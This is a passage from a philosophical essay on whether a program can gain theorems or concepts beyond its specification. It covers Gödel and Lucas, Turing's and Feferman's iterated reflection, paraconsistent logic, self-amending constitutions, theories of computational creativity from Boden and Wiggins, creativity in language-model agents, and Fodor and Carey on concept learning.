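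Rogers raised the same difficulty about the arguer's own mind. As Lucas reported it, Gödel's theorem counts against mechanism only if people have a special way of asserting their own consistency while remaining consistent. Lucas thought they do, because a mind can have good informal reasons for believing itself consistent and can also resolve to remove any contradiction that turns up. But resolving to remove contradictions is not evidence that there are none, and informal confidence has misled even specialists. In 1932 Alonzo Church published a system of logic intended to avoid the known paradoxes, and three years later his students Stephen Kleene and Rosser proved it inconsistent. Lucas himself cited naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

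Paul Benacerraf worked out in 1967 how much of the argument holds. If a machine produces a person's mathematical reasoning, and that reasoning is consistent, the person cannot know both which machine produces it and that it is consistent. This limits self-knowledge but does not show that the person is not a machine.

Gödel himself concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that the human mind can never solve. If some machine lists every arithmetical sentence that people could ever prove, and all of these sentences are true, then by Gödel's first theorem the list omits a true arithmetical sentence, which people could never prove. Gödel doubted that any problem was unsolvable in this absolute sense, but he did not claim that his theorem ruled it out. His conclusion therefore leaves open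 the possibility that a program could extend its axioms as well as any person can.

### How much risk a new axiom carries

Adding an axiom can produce a contradiction even when the old axioms are consistent and the new one is true. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The resulting theory, S, includes Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so it also proves that S is inconsistent. If a program working in S adds the true statement "S is consistent", its theory becomes contradictory.

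The problem here comes from the false axiom in S. Adding the statement of a theory's consistency to a consistent theory can cause a contradiction, but not if everything the theory proves about the numbers is true, because then the added statement is also true.

Other additions are safe even without that assumption. The sentence Rosser used in 1936 amounts to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter proof of its negation". A consistent system with a little arithmetic proves neither this sentence nor its negation, so it stays consistent if it adds either one. A program could repeatedly add the Rosser sentence for its current axioms. Each addition would give it a theorem it could not prove before, and if its original axioms were consistent, no contradiction would ever appear. This holds even after infinitely many additions, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely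 many axioms and so would already have been available at an earlier stage.

The claim that a system must risk contradiction to get beyond its axioms is therefore false for new theorems. It is also false for new concepts, since adding multiplication to Presburger arithmetic does not risk inconsistency. The program that adds Rosser sentences does risk error, because adding a sentence's negation instead would be just as consistent but would give the program a false axiom.

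### Adding consistency statements without end

Turing asked how far a system could get by repeatedly adding the statement of its own consistency. His paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which Copeland (2004) reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, starts from a theory and strengthens it step by step. With Peano arithmetic as the starting theory, the first two steps are:

T₀ = Peano arithmetic

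T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

By Gödel's second theorem, T₀ cannot prove its own consistency, so T₁ is stronger. T₁ cannot prove that T₁ is consistent, but T₂ can. The process can continue past the finite steps by using infinite ordinals to number the later ones, starting with ω, which comes after every finite number, and then ω + 1. In the general rule given by Frittaion (2024) in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, the theory at a limit such as ω is the union of all the earlier theories, and the theory at ω + 1 adds the statement that this union is consistent.

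To write that statement in arithmetic, the system needs a finite description of the axioms, in effect a program that lists them. Many programs list the same axioms, and which one the system uses matters a great deal.

Even the starting theory can be described in a misleading way. Suppose its axioms are described as those of Peano arithmetic, together with "0 = 1" if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, these are exactly the usual axioms. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if the theory described this way is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would make "0 = 1" an axiom. A system that adds the consistency statement, worded this way, can therefore prove the conjecture at the first step. Whoever chose the description had to guess whether the conjecture is true. If it is false, the system will contradict itself, because it can also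 check the counterexample.

Turing proved that every true statement that all numbers pass some mechanical test is provable at stage ω + 1, for a suitable description of the stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, the proof uses a program that lists the stages below ω and tests the numbers as it goes. While every number up to n passes, the program lists the ordinary stage n. If some number fails, it lists the stage just above the limit, which includes the statement that the limit theory is consistent. The limit theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Hence if the limit theory is consistent, every number passes. Stage ω + 1 adds the statement that the limit theory is consistent, so it proves that every number passes.

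According to the same entry, the proof relies on the program that describes the stages and does not use the infinitely many consistency statements added before ω. Knowing that the program describes the stages properly requires already knowing that every number passes the test. Turing recognised this, writing that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", because a proof of Fermat's last theorem by this method would assume that the theorem was true. He said that in such a system the mathematician uses intuition to recognise that a formula stands for an ordinal, and the remaining steps are mechanical.

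### What Feferman proved

A consistency statement means only that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1", which can be checked mechanically for each number. Turing hoped to prove more with a stronger kind of axiom, local reflection, which adds the statement "if the theory proves P, then P" for each sentence P. According to *Feferman’s Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025), Turing conjectured that a system could prove every true sentence of arithmetic by repeating this step along suitable ordinals.

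Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in his 1962 paper *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*. Everything that local reflection yields already follows from Peano arithmetic together with all the true statements of the kind Turing's theorem covers. If the theory proves P, then P was already available. If it does not, then "no number codes a proof of P" is a true statement of that kind, and "if the theory proves P, then P" follows from it.

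Feferman then considered uniform reflection, which adds "for every number x, if the theory proves P(x), then P(x)" for each formula P. A theory can prove P(0), P(1) and every later instance separately without proving that P holds of all numbers. Uniform reflection lets a theory draw that conclusion if it can prove that every instance is provable. Feferman proved that by repeating this step along a suitable path of ordinals, a theory can prove any true sentence of arithmetic. The result also depends on classical logic. Frittaion shows that some true sentences cannot be proved this way when starting instead from Heyting arithmetic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

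The choice of path supplies the missing information in Feferman's theorem, which appears to give a way past Gödel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a path that leads to a proof of a sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. The paths can be surprisingly short. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that ω + 1 steps are enough for any true sentence that consists of "for every x there is a y such that for every z" followed by a mechanical test. They regard such bounds as a negative result, because the number of steps does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the right description of the steps.

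A program could avoid choosing by following one path fixed in advance. But any theory on that path that has a finite description is a formal system, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. Even a path through all the ordinals that programs can describe may not be enough. *Consistency of formal systems*, a post to a logic mailing list, reports that Feferman and Clifford Spector found such paths along which uniform reflection fails to prove some true statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical test".

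How much a program gains on its own therefore depends on what it can know about its path. If the axioms of T₀ are true, every theory along a genuine path is also true, and T₁, T₂ and their successors are stronger. According to a post on the same list, such a theory expresses part of people's mathematical knowledge, at least implicitly, if they know that its label stands for an ordinal. A program can know this for simple labels, so it can safely extend its theory a long way. For the labels that would settle open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, it would need to know the answer first or risk using a description that might make its theory inconsistent.

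### Machines that make mistakes

Turing drew a different lesson from the logical theorems. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Copeland also reprints, he imagined a machine that rewrote its own instructions until they had changed beyond recognition, making progress its makers had not foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a teacher but added much more. For some logical systems, no machine can always determine whether a formula is provable, so a machine that never answers wrongly must sometimes fail to answer. Turing considered the objection that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually decide.

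Turing replied that people make blunders when they try new methods, and that machines should be allowed to make them too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

His remark is about error, which is a weaker failing than contradiction. The theory S above contains a false axiom but is still consistent. However, a machine that tries unproved methods may derive both a sentence and its negation, and it then needs a way to continue. It could withdraw an assumption, as Rogers proposed, or keep the contradiction and reason in a logic that limits what can be derived from it.

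### Logics that tolerate contradiction

The classical proof of explosion, for any sentence Q, has three lines:

1. P and not-P (the contradiction)
2. P or Q (from P)
3. Q (from line 2 and not-P)

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Most such logics drop the step to line 3, called disjunctive syllogism. In the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest introduced in 1979, a sentence can be both true and false. Suppose P is both and Q is only false. Then "P or Q" is true because P is true, and not-P is true because P is also false, but Q is not true. The step to line 3 can therefore lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion, so the logic does not allow it.

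A contradiction can still have widespread consequences in a logic that drops explosion, the rule that a contradiction proves every sentence. Frittaion describes minimal logic as intuitionistic logic, the usual logic of constructive mathematics, without explosion. In minimal logic, a contradiction still proves the negation of every sentence.

Priest and others have described arithmetics that allow contradictions. In one example, all numbers from ten upwards are treated as a single number. In the Logic of Paradox, "10 = 11" is then both true and false, while "0 = 1" is only false. Every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers is still true, though it may also be false. Only eleven objects remain, so a program can check any sentence by going through them. It can therefore list every truth of arithmetic, which no single consistent formal system can do.

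A paraconsistent program can accept every truth of arithmetic, and some contradictions, without accepting every sentence. Lucas did not consider such a machine because he assumed that an inconsistent machine would prove everything. But the program accepts all the truths by lowering the standard for accepting a sentence, so it also accepts many falsehoods, and its acceptance of Goldbach's conjecture would be no evidence that the conjecture is true. It also can't always rule out one of two options and infer the other. Someone who knows that the keys are in the drawer or the coat, and finds that they are not in the drawer, will look in the coat. A paraconsistent program needs a further rule to determine when this inference is safe. Tolerating a contradiction can give a system time to find out which belief is wrong, but it does not correct that belief.

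### A constitution that amends itself

Lawyers face a related problem when a constitution's amendment clause is used to change that same clause. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this involves a contradiction. Suppose that the clause permits amendment by procedure X and by no other, and that a legislature uses X to replace it with a clause naming procedure Y. One can set out the reasoning that is meant to make the new clause valid:

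1. The constitution may be amended by X and by no other procedure.
2. The legislature has used X to adopt a clause that permits amendment by Y and by no other procedure.
3. Therefore the constitution may be amended by Y and by no other procedure.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which is supposed to justify it. Ross also objected to laws that refer to themselves. His solution was an unwritten higher rule that people must obey the authority named in the clause until that authority appoints a successor, and then obey the successor. The higher rule never changes, so it resembles the "time-invariant" rules that Turing attributed to a learning machine.

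The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, rejects the assumption that an amendment becomes valid by inference from the old clause. He grants that under this assumption nearly every self-amendment is contradictory, if two laws conflict whenever one forbids what the other permits. The only exceptions he finds are amendments that reorder or renumber sections, such as Pennsylvania's of 1967 and Minnesota's of 1974. Under his alternative, the acceptance model, a change becomes law because people and officials accept it, which they may do afterward. A possible example is the United States Constitution, whose Article VII set its own terms for ratification, replacing the amendment procedure of the Articles of Confederation.

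In 1883 an Iowa court rejected an amendment that had won the required popular vote, because the amendment clause also required both houses of the legislature to agree to it, and they had not. Acceptance in Suber's sense therefore has to include what courts and officials do as well as how people vote.

Ross's contradiction also depends on keeping the old clause as a premise after its replacement. Two incompatible clauses can be in force at different times without contradiction. The same is true of a program that replaces an axiom with its negation. The old and new theories may both be consistent. The update rule changes one into the other, and that step does not have to be a valid inference in either theory.

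Suber's answer only partly carries over to programs. The people who accept a new constitution are not part of the old one, but a program's update rule is part of its specification. If the program adopts a new axiom only after consulting experimental data or a human teacher, some of the acceptance comes from outside the specification. If it uses no outside input, it can still change its theory without contradicting itself, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the rule that someone gave it.

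## The view that following rules can itself produce something new

The first two views assume that a program cannot produce anything new merely by following its rules, but others reject this. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi thinks computation is itself a source of novelty. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued that the most radical creativity changes the rules of a way of thinking, and that programs can model this. The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks how a new idea connects with the rest of the mind that gains it.

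### Fazi's case for machine thought

Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, suggests that new behaviour in computing might come "not from breaking mechanical rules, but from following them". She objects to what she calls the simulative paradigm, in which people judge a machine by how well it imitates human beings or living things. By that standard, a computer is creative if it improvises jazz or writes a moving speech. Critics often rely on the same standard when they argue that machines cannot produce anything new because computing abstracts from lived experience. Fazi accepts that machines differ from living things in this way, but not that the difference makes their thought inferior.

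One of Fazi's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and could evaluate 200 million positions per second. She argues that it won because it thought in a completely different way from Kasparov, and that such thought may be new precisely because it is mechanical. She makes similar points about trading algorithms and about neural networks that their programmers cannot follow.

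Fazi is right that resemblance to people is a poor test of novelty, and Deep Blue's play was new to chess. But IBM's engineers chose how Deep Blue searched and scored positions, so its play went beyond its specification only in the weak sense that nobody foresaw the moves.

In *Contingent Computation* (2018), Fazi makes the more ambitious claim that all computation generates novelty, which she restates in *Machines That Create* (2024). She starts from Gödel's first theorem and Turing's 1936 proof that some functions are incomputable, and concludes that computation contains indeterminacy of its own, before anyone applies it to the world. She regards indeterminacy as potential, and potential as the source of anything new. In her view, a computation produces novelty by running as specified, because it turns something indeterminate into something determinate.

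She distinguishes this indeterminacy from randomness, unpredictability and malfunction, and from the variety that data or users bring into a computer from outside. She associates machine learning, including generative AI, with this external variety, because it deals with the world's variability by estimating probabilities.

### Whether the theorems show an indeterminacy

The best-known form of Turing's result is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist.

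Even given this proof, the rules determine every step a program takes, and the program either halts or runs forever. Whether one particular program halts is also computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, though people may not know which. The proof shows only that no single program can answer the question correctly for all programs.

Gödel's theorem gives Fazi better support, since it shows that axioms can leave something open. If a consistent set of axioms neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence is true in some structures that satisfy the axioms and false in others. But a program that derives theorems from those axioms will never print the sentence or its negation. Because following the rules does not settle the sentence, it cannot be the step that turns indeterminacy into something new.

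The theorems also do not apply to all computation. Presburger arithmetic is complete, and a program can decide every sentence in it, so the program's work involves neither incompleteness nor incomputability.

Turing's theorem strengthens his reply to Lovelace, because it shows that even with unlimited time, people would have no general method for foreseeing what programs will do. But this is unpredictability, and Fazi says she means something else. She presents her argument as a philosophical reading of the theorems, and someone who already believes that every process realises a potential can accept it. On that view, however, adding two and two also produces novelty, so the claim does not help decide whether a program can gain a theorem, concept, hypothesis or goal that its specification lacked.

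### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguished combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, a style or way of thinking with its own rules, and finds possibilities in it that nobody had found before. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its defining rules. Boden's usual example of this was August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking in terms of chains.

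Boden thought AI could model all three kinds of creativity. She regarded whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. She also distinguished ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. FERMAT's rediscovery of multiplication could therefore count as creative in the first sense, although the concept is ancient.

Boden wrote in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), that in the deepest cases of creativity, people think something that their conceptual spaces did not previously allow. Thornton (2009) asked his students in what sense a concept is impossible for someone who can construct it. Boden's theory suggests that the concept was impossible under the old rules and became possible when the person changed them. But this leaves open what guides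 the change, and whether that is a further rule.

### Wiggins's three sets of rules

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins turned Boden's theory into a formal framework. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, begins with a universe U that contains every possible concept, complete or partial. A creator has three sets of rules, all written in one language L:

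- R selects the members of U that belong to the conceptual space, C.
- T determines how the creator moves from concepts it has to further ones.
- E evaluates the concepts it finds.

For example, an expert organist and a beginner may both try to harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach. They share R, the rules of the style, but the expert has a much better T.

Boden did not separate R from T, and separating them reveals cases that her account missed. A valuable concept may belong to C but be unreachable with the creator's T, in which case the creator can change T without changing the style. T may also lead outside C, which Wiggins calls aberration. If E assigns a high value to what the creator finds there, the creator has a reason to revise R so that C includes it. But if E assigns no value to anything in U, no revision of R or T will help, and the designer has to intervene.

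Wiggins used the framework to question Boden's view that transformation is more significant than exploration. A change to R might add to C only one concept of little interest, whereas an exploratory search might find something extremely valuable that everyone else had missed. He added that an outside observer often could not tell which process had occurred.

### Search one level up

R and T are themselves expressions in L, so a creator can search for better rules in the same way that it searches for better concepts. Wiggins describes the two searches with lists of the same form. If i and j are the procedures that apply the rules, and M is a language for describing expressions in L, the lists are:

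exploration: (U, L, i, j, R, T, E)

transformation: (L, M, i, j, R′, T′, E′)

In the second list, L takes the place of the universe. R′ selects the well-formed sets of rules, T′ determines how to move from one set to another, and E′ evaluates the results. Transformational creativity is therefore exploratory creativity at a higher level, as the computer scientist Alan Bundy had suggested informally.

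Someone who thinks that programs only work out what people put into them can accept this result as a restatement of the regress argument, because people specified the space of the higher search and wrote its rules. A follower of Boden can accept it too, because the system follows rules to reach a concept that its working rules excluded. They agree about what the program did, but the first person compares the result with the whole program, while the follower of Boden compares it with the program's earlier rules.

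Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, recognise the difficulty and conclude that, in real cases, one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point for exploration. They also propose that transformational creativity occurs whenever a learner changes its hypothesis in response to growing experience. This definition seems too broad, since the weather program would qualify every time it adjusted its line.

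*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that a creative system could have many levels, each searching the rules of the one below, but the regress argument applies to any number of levels.

Evaluation is a further constraint. In Wiggins's minimal version, a change of rules is valuable if it gives the creator access to a new concept already valued under E. Kekulé's ring fits this description because chemists judged it by whether it explained the data, a standard they already held. A system that works this way can change how it thinks, but what it values at the lower level stays the same. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) makes a related criticism of optimised systems, describing their inventiveness as search "within a space someone else has bounded and scored".

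Wiggins also thought that a transformational creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules, since otherwise it could change them only by lucky accident. His formal argument requires only that the creator be able to represent its rules and alter them, which a program with access to its own code can do.

### Hard limits and unlikely ideas

Wiggins's R either admits or excludes a concept, but a search can miss a concept that R admits. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) argues that exploration and transformation differ in degree, because biases limit some searches and strict constraints limit others.

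Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, go further and drop the rules that exclude concepts. They say that a benzene ring was valid for Kekulé but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. In their model, a creator has a "topology", which gives the probability of finding each new idea from the ideas it already has. When the creator gets stuck, it searches for a better topology. They do not accept that this second search is merely exploration at a higher level, since it is probably much slower than the search for ideas and probably has a different objective.

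Luke and Cronin's account answers Thornton's question, because the supposedly impossible concept was only improbable. It also weakens Boden's claim that people can come to think what they previously could not. Luke and Cronin admit that their model may be of little use to AI. If people need transformation mainly because they have small working memories and strong biases, computers may need it less.

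### Squares from addition

In Wiggins's framework, moving up a level changes the rules R but not the language L in which they are written. Suppose that U is the natural numbers and L consists of the formulas of Presburger arithmetic. If R is the formula for "x is even", the system could replace it with "x leaves remainder 1 on division by 3" and so get a new conceptual space. But no replacement for R could give it the set of perfect squares, because no formula in L defines that set.

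The system can still produce the squares by following a rule in L. Suppose it starts with the list 0, 1. At each step T takes the last two numbers, a and b, and adds to the list the number z for which

z + a = b + b + 2

This gives 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. It works because the squares on either side of n² are (n − 1)² and (n + 1)², which add up to 2n² + 2. The rule uses only addition, but applying it repeatedly produces a set that addition alone cannot define.

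This is better evidence for the view than the theorems Fazi cites. It involves no randomness, error or outside data, and nobody has to give the system a definition of squares or multiplication. The system can find out whether 50 is a square by continuing the list until it passes 50. But it cannot write "x is a square" as a formula in L, so it cannot adopt that condition as its new R without a new symbol or a richer language.

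A defender of the unfolding view can point out that the procedure for applying T repeatedly is part of the specification, so the squares were implicit in the system from the start. They were implicit in the program as a whole but not in its vocabulary, so an argument that a system can never produce anything its vocabulary cannot define would fail.

### Benson-Tilsen's four kinds of novelty

In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, defines novelty as structure that a mind acquires and did not already contain "fully explicitly". Content that was only implicit can therefore be new to the mind that works it out, which avoids much of the dispute over whether it was already there. He sorts novelty into four overlapping kinds by how it relates to the rest of the mind.

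Endosystemic novelty fits into the existing system as its other parts do, like a new word in a language. Diasystemic novelty consists of many coordinated changes throughout the system. When mathematicians began to write equations in symbols instead of sentences, they changed how they did algebra in general. Parasystemic novelty forms a part that is tightly connected within itself but only loosely connected to everything else. Benson-Tilsen thinks quantum mechanics is like this for most people who learn it, because they keep using their everyday physics alongside it. Ectosystemic novelty stays outside the system, like a foreign language that a community encounters but does not absorb.

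Benson-Tilsen describes Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs the predictions of all computable hypotheses, as made of ectosystemic novelty. The method may come to rely on a predictor it previously gave little weight, but it connects that predictor with the others only by comparing how well they predict. It does not use ideas from one predictor to improve another. He thinks Garrabrant induction, which works like a market in predictions, integrates its parts slightly more.

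Benson-Tilsen's classification concerns how thoroughly a change is integrated into a system's reasoning, which the theorems do not measure. A new algebraic notation may change everything mathematicians do, even if it lets them prove nothing that they could not have proved in words. A new axiom may yield theorems that were out of reach before but hardly affect the rest of a system's reasoning. But Benson-Tilsen gives no measure of integration and explains the four kinds mainly through analogies, so two people could reasonably disagree about where to place a given change. He himself disagrees with those who treat quantum mechanics as a shift throughout a mind.

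### The case against transformation in language-model agents

Boden thought AI could model transformational creativity, but Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, deny that present agents built on language models have it. They accept that such agents can show combinational and exploratory creativity. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the agent chooses its actions by sampling from them. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that the agent therefore stays within a statistical model of human language. Some agents can write tools that their designers did not provide, but they use the same model to write them.

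They distinguish hyperpolation from interpolation, which means finding points between the examples a system has seen, and from extrapolation, which means going beyond them. If the examples lie along a line, hyperpolation would mean finding a point off the line. They think transformational creativity requires hyperpolation, along with the invention of new laws to explain evidence. They cite a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, found by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They regard this as closer to extrapolation.

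The argument from sampling is weaker than it looks, because a standard language model gives every possible next piece of text some probability and so excludes no sentence unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones. A description of a new geometry may be extremely improbable, but how improbable is an empirical question, and it depends on the prompt and on the results an agent gets from its tools. Luke and Cronin would say the same of Kekulé and the ring. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves accept that further training might push a model away from what it learned from human text.

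Their argument also does not match their definition. They treat transformational creativity as recognisable from the output alone, but they deny it to agents mainly because of how agents produce output. If only the output matters, the sampling process cannot rule out such creativity in advance.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) offers another reason for doubt. In its theory, a system extends its concepts only in directions where its present concepts leave patterned errors. The paper suggests, as an interpretation rather than an empirical finding, that language models may therefore recombine ideas well but struggle to form truly new abstractions. The same restriction would apply to anyone who wants evidence before adopting a concept. If the weather program's errors traced a curve, for example, they would be good evidence for going beyond straight lines.

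On the other side, *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into search procedures for language models. Its transformational procedure changes the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed. Franceschelli and Musolesi could reply that the model also samples the new rules. The question is then, again, whether to judge novelty against the earlier rules or against the whole program.

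### Whether anyone could test for it

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) says that transformational creativity is still understudied in research on language models. Franceschelli and Musolesi call the problem of testing for it "open, and potentially unsolvable". One existing method gives a system examples from a space with n dimensions and asks it to extend them to a space with n + 1. But whoever designs the test must already have thought of the extra dimension, which is itself a creative step. Franceschelli and Musolesi expect people to recognise the purest cases only when they appear, for instance if an agent invents a new programming paradigm.

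Boden's distinction between personal and historical novelty makes the problem more tractable, because a test of personal novelty can use a dimension that the designer knows but the system does not. Experimenters could ask a model trained only on chemistry from before Kekulé's proposal to explain the data on benzene. If it suggested a ring, the idea would be new to it, provided that no later chemistry had reached the model and the prompt had not described rings. Even then, as Wiggins noted, the answer might not reveal whether the model had changed its rules or had explored a space that already included rings. Experimenters could check this in a program with an explicit R by inspecting its rules, but a language model has no such list.

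Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, sets conditions on the whole process. A machine must represent its environment, perceive it within a limited scope, identify conflicts, intervene, observe the consequences and update its knowledge. It must also revise its scope, build larger structures from local steps, take values into account and support its life with people. In this account, revising the scope separates creativity from routine optimisation, much as changing R does in Wiggins's.

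Researchers could test several of these conditions separately. Zeng's examples include programs that divide a shape into four-sided pieces, where each new piece changes the boundary that the program works on next. An experimenter could check whether detecting a bad piece changes what such a program examines. But Zeng leaves measurement criteria to future work and says that the conditions are necessary, not a pass-or-fail checklist. They could therefore rule out a machine that plainly lacked one of them, but could not settle the case of a machine that met them all to some degree.

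The conditions about values and life with people are harder to justify as tests of creativity because they make a machine's creativity depend partly on its effects on others. A machine that invented an entirely new weapon, for example, might not qualify. Zeng warns that a creative machine without value-based limits may be dangerous, but by his own conditions such a machine would not be genuinely creative.

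*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) recommends testing different ways of forming concepts separately. It distinguishes reflexive, analogical and problem-driven creation from the bridging of distant fields, and argues that skill in one probably cannot replace skill in another. If so, a system's success at recombination and search would not be evidence for or against its ability to invent a new basic concept.

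## Whether a learner can acquire a concept it could not already express

A program that adds multiplication to a theory of addition gains a concept that its old vocabulary could not define. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that learning could produce such a concept, even in people. He argued that a learner must already be able to express a concept in order to learn it. If he was right, learning cannot give a learner a richer vocabulary than the one it began with.

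### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He supposed that people think in an internal language, whose basic symbols are primitive concepts and whose longer expressions are complex concepts. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), sets out the argument in a form she takes from the philosopher Georges Rey. It has three premises:

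1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming one of them.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis about a new concept only by combining concepts it already has.
3. Most concepts that people express with a single simple word, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.

To learn the concept of a dog, a child would have to confirm a hypothesis about which things are dogs. But the right hypothesis can't be stated using only other concepts, so the child would already need the concept of a dog to state it. Fodor concluded that nobody learns such concepts, and at the time he thought they were innate. In a debate published in 1980, he denied that anyone could learn "a conceptual system richer than the one that one already has".

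Fodor's critics reject different premises. According to Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the third because he thinks many of these concepts do have parts. Carey accepts the third but rejects the other two. The psychologist Jean Mandler and the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reject the first, and Margolis and Laurence have also argued against the second by describing how a child could learn a primitive concept.

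Mandler explained her objection at a symposium with Fodor, transcribed as *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). She thought newborns probably don't test hypotheses, because they have no concepts to state them in. In her theory, infants attend to how things move and redescribe what they see using about sixteen innate spatial notions, such as "container", "contact" and "start of path". Their concept of an animal, for example, is something that starts moving without contact, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. If she is right, infants form concepts without testing hypotheses, but they do it by combining innate notions, so her theory doesn't explain how they could acquire a concept that those notions can't express.

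At the same symposium, Fodor presented a stronger version of the argument that did not need the third premise. He held that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it. To learn what a bachelor is, a person must consider the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. But someone who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept of a bachelor, so there is nothing left to learn. He gave a similar argument in *LOT 2* (2008), where he called the notion of concept learning confused. He no longer inferred that concepts were innate, because people might acquire them by some process other than learning, as a gosling imprints on its mother.

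### Concepts assembled from known parts

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply to Fodor's charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who missed a class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance, and knows the individual moves but not their order. She watches her classmates, memorizes the sequence with mistakes, and corrects it over several viewings until only one move is missing. When she notices that move, she is confident of the whole sequence before she has put it together in her mind. The charge does not apply because she has confirmed the hypothesis before she first forms the complete concept.

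Someone less confident might form the complete concept and then watch the dance again to check it. Margolis and Laurence find it plausible that she has learned the concept once she forms it, and that the later viewings only confirm that it fits this dance.

The example is a good answer to Fodor's later argument, which treats being able to assemble a concept as already having it, but not to his 1980 claim. The dancer could always have expressed the sequence, just as a program limited to addition can write "x leaves remainder 7 on division by 31" for the first time without gaining any expressive power. Refuting the 1980 claim requires describing a learner that acquires a concept it could not express by combining its old ones.

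### How children learn the number words

Carey thinks children acquire concepts they could not already express when they learn to count. In her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts* she called the process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A learner first acquires a set of words that are related to one another but have little other meaning, and then gives them meaning by matching their structure to something it already understands.

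According to Carey, young children have three ways of representing quantity. One keeps track of individual objects but holds only about three at a time. Another represents the approximate size of a collection, and is better at telling 10 from 20 than 10 from 11. The third comes with language, in words and endings that mark "a", "some" or more than one. None of these can represent exactly seven. Children go beyond them in several steps:

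1. Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" and so on while attending to one object at a time. The list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
2. They learn that "one" means a single object, and seven to nine months later they learn what "two" means. "Three" and "four" follow. Carey proposes that the child stores a model of a small set for each word, and applies the word to any set whose members pair off with the members of the model.
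3. While counting, the child notices, perhaps without being aware of it, that the last word in a count of three objects is the word she already uses for three.
4. She matches the order of the words to the order of sets that grow by one object, and infers that each next word in her list stands for one more.

After the last step, the child takes "seven" to mean exactly seven. The process takes a year and a half or more, and the evidence suggests the final change is abrupt. Before that change, a child who knows "two" but not "three" shows the same limit when asked to count out objects, estimate a number or say what happens when someone adds an object. Adults without a list of number words also seem to lack concepts of exact large numbers. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã people of the Amazon and of deaf people who grew up without a conventional language.

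The child does not yet have the general idea of a whole number, because her inference covers only the words in her list. Children realise later that there is no highest number, and Carey thinks they need further episodes of bootstrapping before they understand fractions.

### Whether the inference presupposes the concept

Georges Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, objects that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is meant to explain. The sets a child has counted are consistent with infinitely many rules for counting. For example, the count could start again after "five", as hours do after twelve. Rey argues that the child must already be able to express the right rule in order to settle on it, and that an analogy between words and sets helps only a child who understands the analogy.

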